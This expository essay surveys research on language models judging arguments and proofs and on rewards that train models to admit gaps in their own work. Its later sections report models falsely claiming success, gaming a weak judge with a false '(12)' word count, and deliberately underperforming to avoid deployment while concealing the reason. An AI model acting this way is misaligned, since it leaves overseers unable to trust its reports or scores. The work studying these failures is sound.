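In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test of how well models judge arguments that cannot be proved. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Philosophers seldom settle such questions, yet people on both sides often agree that an objection is important. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. His objection is sensible if Alice has ignored the issue, but nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases. People can agree on this whether or not they accept utilitarianism.

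The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on topics such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
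| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose that, under a position, X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true and either would imply Z, so Z has a 75 per cent chance. Without X, the chance of Z falls to 50 per cent, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1 and the product is 1/3.

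The scales also separate how well a critique is supported from how confidently it is worded. "X is wrong, for these reasons" and "X may be wrong, for these reasons" get the same strength score, because strength depends only on the reasons. Overclaiming can lower the correctness score.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One attempted refutation of the principle that facts alone never imply an "ought" starts from two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Proponents claim that both premises are purely descriptive.

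The inference is valid, so checking the deduction won't expose the flaw. The dispute is about whether both premises are free of moral claims.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The word appears there only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. The premise could be true even if nobody ought to do anything, just as a child can believe in ghosts when there are none. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

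According to another critique, the moral claim is in the second premise. For the argument to work, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" must imply that whenever she believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. It noted that the first premise describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this "a well-known fallacy". Like "standard arguments" in the failed First Proof solutions, that phrase appeals to common knowledge at the point where the argument fails. Cooper and colleagues consider the mistake fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Giving models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

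### How well models rank the critiques

Cooper and colleagues score a judge model by comparing how it and an expert rank critiques of the same position. If the expert scores one critique higher than another by a gap g, the model's error on that pair is

- 0 if the model also scores that critique higher,
- g/2 if it scores them equally,
- g if it scores the other one higher.

The measure averages the errors over the pairs for each position, then over positions. A model that preferred the bad Aunt Dahlia critique to the good one would have an error of 1 on that pair, because Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, gave the bad one 0 and the good one 1. But a model that gave the bad critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have no error, because the measure tests only whether a model can pick the better critique, not whether it recognises a worthless one.

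OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090. Random scores gave 0.173, and two small models did no better. A random judge loses half of each gap on average, so the average gap must be about 0.35. GPT-5's error is 23 per cent of that, which means it got nearly a quarter of the comparisons wrong when each is weighted by its gap. The paper appeared in July 2026 but dates from September 2025, and newer models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up to the dataset, reports 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 in a small evaluation.

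Extended thinking hardly helped the 2025 models. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it, and four of those pairs appear here.

| Judge model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Extended thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left one unchanged. The average improvement was about 0.001, far smaller than the uncertainty in any single score. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

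That may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems, because the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended thinking reasoned before they answered. The follow-up compared reasoning with giving a score immediately. Reasoning cut the error of Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, from 0.108 to 0.100. Some reasoning therefore seems to help, at least in a strong model, while the 2025 results suggest that more of it adds little.

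### Are the ratings only opinions?

All these scores measure agreement with Cooper, so one could object that a model with a high error may simply disagree with her philosophy. The best evidence against this objection comes from critiques that other experts also rated. Cooper and colleagues compared raters using a second measure, a weighted average of the differences on the separate scales, with half the weight on the overall score. Identical ratings would differ by 0.

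| Expert | Critiques rated | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts agree with Cooper more than GPT-5 does, though they are between two thirds and four fifths as far from her as the model is. If their differences were purely a matter of taste, we could hardly expect a model to agree with her much more than they do.

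However, many of the differences were not matters of taste. In a separate test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Their initial scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final scores differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's scores differed from that average by 0.169.

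A good part of the initial disagreement seems to have come from oversights. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and so before discussion could produce agreement through social pressure. The rechecking alone reduced her difference from the final average, which includes her own scores, from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult judge models' verdicts, but she felt that rereading helped her much more.

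Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a critique of the position that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and four experts gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the position already accounted for this objection, since anyone who proposes relocating households presumably knows that some won't want to move.

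Another critique concerned the claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison. The objection about opinions is correct here, because the critique's force depends on an intuition that some people don't share.

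But in another case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on its strength, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The ranking error also gives the most weight to pairs with a large gap, such as the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, where only one rating is defensible. The ratings are least reliable in the middle of the scale, where Cooper and colleagues sometimes couldn't give a reason for differences of up to 0.3.

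None of these checks would catch a blind spot shared by the raters, a small group who worked on the same project. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### Training a judge on the ratings

The follow-up used the experts' ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B as a judge that outputs a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning. Training it to reason first would have required examples of good reasoning, which experts find much harder to write than ratings. The judge's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, probabilities of 60 per cent for 2 and 40 per cent for 3 give a rating of 2.4.

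Training on that average alone would have a loophole. A model could match a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, although it would then be predicting that the critique is either worthless or perfect. The researchers instead trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so that the target probability of each digit d was proportional to

exp(−(d − m)² ÷ 2s²),

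where m is the expert's rating on the digit scale and s sets the width of the curve. A near miss therefore costs little and a distant one costs a lot.

They split the dataset into training and test critiques in five ways. The trained model beat the original on the test critiques every time, and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. Longer training helped further. On one of the five splits, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve passes through a smaller set of 262 critiques. That last result is a large gain from very little data, but it comes from only one split.

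Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could make such gains by recognising the author's style, without understanding the arguments. In their dataset, the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test this, they had the trained model rate reworded critiques, and it kept its advantage over the original model. When the critiques were translated into Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five divisions after three passes. After twelve passes, its error in Mandarin was 0.055 on the one division tested, nearly as low as in English.

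These tests rule out mere memorisation of the wording of the training examples, but the model could still be relying on cues that survive rewording, such as length or the order in which a critique makes its points.

### Worthless critiques with top marks

Most of the improvement came from critiques that deserve low scores. For one split of the data, the researchers looked at the test critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

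| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained model's mean score | Untrained model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 17 model-written critiques and four human-written ones. A difference this large would be unusual by chance, but it rests on few cases.

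The researchers suggest two explanations. The untrained model may have taken the fluency and confidence of model-written text as signs of quality. Or the model-written critiques may be harder to judge because of how they were selected. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with models, had their best judge models rate them, and kept those the judges disagreed on, plus some the judges rated highly. A worthless critique was therefore more likely to get in if it fooled at least one judge. In the follow-up, the researchers call this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

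The rewording test counts somewhat against the style explanation. Even before training, the model gave reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. If polished wording had earned the high ratings, rewording should have lowered the ratings of model-written critiques that lost their polish, or raised those of human-written critiques that gained it. A mistake that many judge models share would survive rewording, but a confident tone might too, so the question remains open. Asking the untrained model to rate new model-written critiques that no judge had filtered would help to settle it.

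Neither explanation accounts for most of the problem. The untrained model gave worthless human-written critiques an average score of 0.62, only 0.10 less than it gave worthless model-written ones, when both should have scored at most 0.1. Judge models also scored flawed competition proofs far too high.

### Naming the form of an argument

A reader has to know what sort of argument they are reading before judging how well it supports its conclusion. Much of the research on classifying arguments uses categories that do not help with this. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), for example, GPT-5.2 correctly classified 78 per cent of sentences on controversial topics as "for", "against" or "no argument". *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 tasks, does include naming an argument's pattern and identifying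 fallacies. Two small DeepSeek models scored between 0.23 and 0.29 out of 1 on the group of tasks that covers these, lower than on any other group.

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models can distinguish types of support. Ten models read the introductions of 70 scientific papers, reconstructed the reasoning step by step, and labelled each step as deduction, induction or abduction (inferring the best explanation for some observations). Three judge models then voted on whether each step's conclusion followed from its premises in the way the label indicated. A step labelled deduction should therefore count as wrong if its premises only made the conclusion likely.

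The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, got 41.4 per cent of its steps right, and the models averaged 28.3 per cent. But these figures depend as much on formatting as on logic. Each deduction had to combine a premise tagged as a general rule with one tagged as a case of it, and any other combination counted as an error. GPT-4o got 15.8 per cent of all its steps right, but 63.4 per cent of its correctly formatted deductions. The scores also don't separate wrong labels from bad inferences, so they can't show how often models present an induction as a deduction.

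### Questions that test an argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued some sixty common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, each with critical questions that can expose its weaknesses. In an example from *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), someone argues by analogy that you don't need sunscreen today because "I did not use sunscreen yesterday and I was fine". One should ask whether the weather is similar and whether the two people have similar skin. If the reason is instead that Dr Smith says sunscreen is unnecessary in May, one should ask whether Dr Smith is an expert on skin and whether other experts agree. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate such questions. Its templates for appeals to popular opinion include asking whether the majority could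 be mistaken.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected about 5,000 questions on 220 texts, mostly from political debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. The best of 11 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions about 57 per cent of the time. Half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker provides for a claim.

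Models were much worse at recognising a useful question. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.54 between two human annotators, but no higher than 0.1 between people and any model that labelled questions directly. When Claude only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled, agreement rose to 0.41. Reference material also helped models judge mathematical proofs. The judges here were models from 2024, and later ones may need less help.

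Critical questions can also test a model's own arguments. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. A judge model identified the scheme in each argument and put that scheme's critical questions to the model that wrote the argument. Two judges then scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable and relevant, and whether together they gave sufficient reason for the conclusion.

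The answers were almost always relevant, but 18 per cent of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion, nearly always sufficiency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two thirds of the failures. The weakest defences were about as long as the strongest but contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", which made up 1.3 per cent of their text, compared with 0.9 per cent elsewhere.

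Hedging does not necessarily make an argument worse. A model that narrows its claim in response to a good objection may be describing its support more accurately, but the scoring reflects only the weakening of the original claim. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasion. A model can therefore lose marks for being candid, as with the mathematical solutions that admitted a gap.

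They also compared the model's reasoning before each verdict with the justification it then gave the reader. In each of the eight models whose reasoning they could examine, the reasoning and the justification used different argument schemes on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were twice as common in the justifications (16 per cent) as in the reasoning (8 per cent). A single judge identified all the schemes, so inconsistent classification may explain part of the difference. If the rest is real, models sometimes justify a verdict to readers with a different kind of argument from the one they used to reach it.

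### Making any argument valid

Another approach is to have models rewrite an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. The philosopher Gregor Betz describes in *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) how he trained a small Llama model to do this, with about 40 automatic checks as rewards. One exercise text argues that wealthy interests are gaining power over American elections, because Super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) are reshaping the system. The model solution is:

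1. Super PACs are reshaping the election system.
2. Super PACs greatly increase their contributors' power to choose candidates.
3. If organisations that increase their contributors' power in this way are reshaping the election system, then the power of wealthy interests is growing.
4. Therefore, the power of wealthy interests is growing.

The original text never states line 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Betz's solution also translates each line into logical notation, so a program can check that the inference is valid and no premise is unnecessary.

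Validity of this kind is easy to obtain, because any argument becomes valid with the extra premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true," as Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*. Someone who has counted 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions in a circle could add the false premise "if the count doubles up to five points, it always doubles" and validly deduce that six points give 32.

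The rewriting is still useful because it puts the doubtful part of the argument on its own line, where a reader can reject it. In the 3,175 arguments that Ryu and colleagues reconstructed, 41 per cent of the premises were unstated in the original text. But checking validity does not show whether to believe such a premise, so somebody still has to make the kind of judgement that Cooper and colleagues asked of their experts.

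Reconstruction can also misrepresent the original argument. An earlier system, built for deductive arguments, wrongly recast 80.6 per cent of inductive arguments as deductive. Ryu and colleagues gave their own system definitions of deduction, induction, abduction and analogy, and had a judge model check each reconstruction for accuracy and completeness. They trained small models on these reconstructions, then on seven other tasks, such as rating arguments and checking legal reasoning. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the score on legal arguments rose from 47 to 59 per cent, while most other gains were below five points. The researchers left fallacious arguments out of the training data because including them made the models worse at the other tasks, where most of the arguments are sound.

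Training taught Betz's model to produce formal reconstructions that passed the checks, which it could never do before. It did much worse in conversation. Betz gave it a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures such as a 34 per cent fall in assaults in one district, and the model replied that the text contained no clear argument. When pressed, it offered three premises about bullying and belonging to support the claim about crime. Betz asked for a premise connecting these to the claim, and it added that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one. It never mentioned the crime figures, which were the text's main evidence.

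## Training models to report the gaps in their proofs

Judge models, referees and proof assistants look for weak steps after a proof is written. A model that reported the weak steps in its own proofs would save much of that work, and the leading developers already ask for something close to this. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked a confident wrong answer as worse than a hedged wrong one, and both as worse than no answer. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, calls for honesty about what the model did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. A model that met this standard would not write "after careful examination" when it had examined nothing. But much of this guidance is about confidence, and a model can be confident in a claim it hasn't proved.

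### When nothing rewards candour

A model rewarded only for correct answers gets nothing for a wrong one, whether or not it admits that it failed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how such a reward affects these admissions. In their main task, a model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each of four given numbers once and equals a target. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit failed attempts. Then they rewarded it only for hitting the target, and ran this second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

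The 20 resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the problems, but the share of their failures that they reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. For the rest, they either stopped without comment or falsely reported success, and these false reports made up between 9 and 28 per cent of all failures. Small random differences in training could greatly change how often a model reported failure. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten training runs continued from the same saved state with different random sampling, and the resulting models reported anywhere from 11 to 88 per cent of their failures.

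On average the models admitted 63 per cent of their failures after the second stage, compared with 68 per cent before it, though half of them admitted more than before. So the reward for correct answers did not consistently teach the models to overclaim here, and whether they admitted failures was largely left to chance. The reward can also make admissions slightly less likely, because they appear only in failed attempts, and training makes the wording of failed attempts less likely. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admissions from this effect in three pairs of runs, the share of failures admitted rose by 19 points on average.

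To fix this, they penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This made the runs much more alike, but it also made the 1.5-billion-parameter models solve fewer problems. Such a penalty can preserve a model's existing candour, but a model that starts out overclaiming needs a reward for behaving differently.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns to grade itself

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe such a reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They first trained a judge model, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score.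 If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has a loophole, because it ignores the list of faults. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with faults that don't exist, and still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports, and trained a meta-verifier to do the same: it checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so some of the rise may come from reports that merely suit it.)

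The last part, the generator, writes a proof and then evaluates it in the verifier's format. Its instructions state that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct, and that it is "totally ok to faithfully present the issues" the generator could not fix. In First Proof's second batch, by contrast, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof.

The generator's reward is

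R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is a rating from 0 to 1 of how accurate its self-evaluation is. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table applies the formula to five cases, with m = 1 wherever the self-evaluation is accurate.

| Proof | Self-evaluation | Calculation | Reward |
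|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal gap (s = 0) | Admits the gap (s′ = 0) | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal gap (s = 0) | Declares the proof complete (s′ = 1) | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × m | 0 |
| Minor gap (s = 0.5) | Admits the gap (s′ = 0.5) | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.62 |
| Sound (s = 1) | Declares the proof complete (s′ = 1) | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound (s = 1) | Reports a fatal gap (s′ = 0) | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 × m | 0.76 |

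The difference between 0.24 and 0 matters most on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose it makes ten attempts at such a problem, all with fatal gaps, and admits the gap in four. A reward only for correct proofs would be zero for every attempt, so the model would learn nothing from them. With this reward, the average is 0.096. Each admission scores 0.144 above average and each false claim 0.096 below it, so training makes admissions more likely. The model still has no reason to fail on purpose, since a sound proof earns at least 0.76.

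Under this formula, a model does best to declare a proof complete whenever the proof is more likely than not to be sound. Suppose a proof has a 60 per cent chance of being sound and otherwise has a fatal gap. Declaring it complete earns an average of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 from the second term, while reporting a fatal gap earns 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096, and a self-grade of 0.5 earns at most 0.12. Calling such proofs complete therefore scores best, although the model will be wrong two times in five. First Proof's third batch also had a break-even point of 50 per cent. Readers who take "complete" to mean "proved" would want a higher one. Deducting a further 0.72 for each false claim of completeness would raise it to 80 per cent.

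Under the marking instructions, a solution also cannot score 1 if it cites a known result without proving it. This would penalise the invented theorems that referees found in First Proof, but it also penalises accurate citations of real theorems. The model therefore learns to avoid relying on the literature rather than to say accurately when it does.

### Self-grades before and after training

Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It could fix flaws the verifier identified, so a good part of the difficulty was in judging its own work.

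Shao and colleagues tested the trained generator on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each up to seven times, guided by its own evaluations. The proofs it graded highest also received significantly higher scores from the verifier than the average attempt did. When it could not fully solve harder competition problems, it typically identified real faults in its proofs. Experts who marked its best proofs credited it with five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90.

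After training, the self-grades evidently carry information. It is less clear how much overclaiming fell, because the paper describes the change only in words and doesn't report how often, before or after training, the generator declared flawed proofs complete. The verifier is also not an independent standard, because training rewarded the self-grades for agreeing with it, and in the competition runs a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. The experts were independent, but they marked only the highest-scoring proofs.

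The model admits the gap in its evaluation, which comes after the proof. The proof may still have "therefore" at the gap, so anyone who copies the proof without the evaluation loses the warning.

### Rewards for better judging

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only the judge. Their training set contains about 20,900 proofs, each labelled correct or incorrect. For most of these, three language models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each source of proofs, and the researchers dropped any source where these checkers disagreed with the labels too often. The researchers rewarded the judge if its verdict matched the label, whatever reasons it gave.

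On 238 proofs labelled by people, accuracy rose from 71.6 to 76.8 per cent for the smallest judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 72.5 to 82.4 per cent for the largest, with 32 billion. The table shows how often the smallest judge rejected the 97 flawed proofs, by type of fault.

| Fault | Share of flawed proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
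| Incomplete logic | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Invented results | 28% | 41% | 56% |
| Unjustified assumptions | 16% | 53% | 62% |

These figures mean that the judge rejected 44 per cent of flawed proofs before training and 57 per cent after it, though it still accepted more than two in five. The overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90 per cent of sound proofs both times, so it became better at finding faults without rejecting noticeably more sound proofs.

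The reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasons, so a correct verdict gets the same reward whether it is based on a real fault or an invented one. Yang and colleagues added a second model that withholds the reward when the reasoning is garbled or repetitive, but unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it does not check the mathematics. The training also does not change authors' marks. A better judge could improve those marks only if someone then used it to reward an author for candour.

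### Rewards for sounder reasoning

The method in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* trains the model that writes the solutions. A miracle step is a jump to the right result from working that doesn't lead there. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct value, x = 73. The researchers suspect that the model often remembers the answer. They tested this by making it answer without any working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83 per cent of the problems where it had written a miracle step, compared with 63 per cent of the problems where its solution had other faults.

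To discourage such steps, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and trained a small model to score solutions against these schemes. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, rewarding one for correct final answers and the other for its marks under the schemes. The table shows the number of flaws in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Flaw | Rewarded for the answer | Rewarded for the reasoning |
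|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions, such as dividing by something that may be zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer working, which gives the model more chances to make them. Sound solutions also became much more common. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the first model found at least one correct and sound solution to 26.7 per cent of the problems, and the second to 62.6 per cent. Gemini judged soundness here, and did so strictly. In a comparison with human labels, it missed 9 of 304 unsound solutions but wrongly flagged 93 of 555 sound ones.

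Overclaims presumably became less common too, since a miracle step is usually an overclaim. But they fell because the model reasoned better, and the experiment didn't test whether it became more candid about the steps it still couldn't justify. The instructions for writing the marking schemes don't include credit for admitting that a step is unproved. If the model wrote "this holds for n = 1, 2 and 3, and I have no proof in general", its solution would probably score about the same as if it had hidden the gap.

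### A separate report, rewarded for honesty

In OpenAI's method, called confessions, the model answers and then writes a report that lists what a good answer had to do, states whether its answer did so, and mentions any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report can reduce the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to a tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

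They argue that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward, even though a confession can also fool the judge. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them is more likely to succeed. If the model then denies the trick, the denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest confession can show exactly how the trick worked, and it is more likely to earn the reward as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time.

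They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted its failures in nearly all of them.

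In a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on tasks unlike those used in training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions became significantly more likely to report a broken requirement and less likely to express only uncertainty. When it had behaved well, training made little difference because false confessions were already rare. Results worsened on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

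Confession training therefore improves reporting itself, which neither ProofVerifier nor the rubric rewards are designed to do. But the false "(12)" remains in the text, so a reader needs the confession to know that it is false. The tests also covered behavior such as tricking a grader or disobeying instructions, and confessing gaps in proofs may be harder. The model more often failed to confess when it had been confused than when it had misbehaved deliberately. Many gaps in proofs probably come from confusion, because the author mistakes an invalid step for a valid one and doesn't know there is anything to confess.

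*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern, that confession training could make the model's answers worse because it changes the weights that produce them. Its method trains the honest reporter as an add-on that is switched off while the model answers.

### Reporting gaps everywhere

A model could hedge by reporting a gap in every proof. DeepSeek's formula lowers the reward by 0.24 if the proof is sound, but on problems where nearly every attempt fails, reporting a gap is nearly always correct. The main safeguard is the rating m, which should fall when the reported fault is vague or invented.

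*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that too large a reward for reporting faults can backfire. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short program and either calls it correct, or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. The researchers deliberately don't check the first verdict, so calling the program correct always earns b. Calling it buggy earns r if the input exposes a bug, and nothing otherwise. If the program is buggy and the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting the bug earns pr on average, so honesty should earn more than calling the program correct when pr is greater than b.

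This rule worked well as a lower limit, since no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly every faulty item. But pr/b could also be too high. At 2, the two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of them, because rewarding "buggy" on faulty programs had also made that answer more likely on correct ones.

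The proposed remedy is to start with a large reward for reporting faults and reduce it once the model gets better at finding them. On a set of logic puzzles, three models trained this way remained at least 67 per cent honest. The same model trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and was at most 47 per cent honest after 160 steps.

Some models confess too readily without any such training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four tendencies, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. (A confession to inventing citations may not always be false, since models do this without special training.)

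### Learning what the judge misses

Under DeepSeek's formula, a generator can lose reward by admitting a gap that the verifier tends to miss. If the verifier detects a fatal gap with probability c and otherwise passes the proof as sound, the second term gives the generator an average of 0.24 × c for admitting the gap and 0.24 × (1 − c) for declaring the proof complete. Admitting the gap therefore earns more only if the verifier detects it more than half the time. If the verifier always misses it, admitting it lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76.

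The smallest ProofVerifier model rejected 44 per cent of flawed proofs before its training and 57 per cent after. If it had been used as the verifier, it would have rewarded overclaims on average before training and candour slightly after. DeepSeek's verifier is a much larger model and probably catches more. But an average can hide differences between kinds of error. A judge may catch nearly every miscalculation and hardly any misapplied theorems, and training would then teach candour only about miscalculations. Confessions have an advantage because the judge reads the admission, which shows where to look, whereas the verifier's score for a proof depends on the proof alone.

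Training doesn't necessarily find every blind spot in the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Unfortunately, models already misapply theorems and appeal to "standard arguments" without being trained to.

The usual remedy is to check each proof many times. The pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. If each check independently had a 60 per cent chance of catching a flaw, all eight would miss it less than once in a thousand times. But a sound proof with a 95 per cent chance of passing each check would pass all eight only 66 per cent of the time.

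Repeating a check does not help if the judge can't detect the flaw. Shao and colleagues also use repeated checks to label new proofs, and in their last two rounds of training these labels replaced human ones entirely. A proof gets a score of 1 if no check finds a confirmed fault, so a flaw that every check misses would train the next verifier to miss it too. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Such comparisons are probably the best protection, provided that the experts examine proofs the judge has passed.

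### Hiding gaps better

The word-count experiment shows how training against a judge can teach a model to hide its failures better. The false "(12)" served only to make a failure look like a success, and the judge accepted it. The evidence is less direct for proofs. Among solutions that got full marks from the model that applied the marking schemes for miracle steps, 17.6 per cent still had unsound reasoning. Training on those marks cannot discourage whatever these solutions had in common, and might encourage it. The researchers also note that their scoring model stays fixed while the model writing the solutions improves. DeepSeek addresses this by retraining its verifier each round on the generator's latest proofs.

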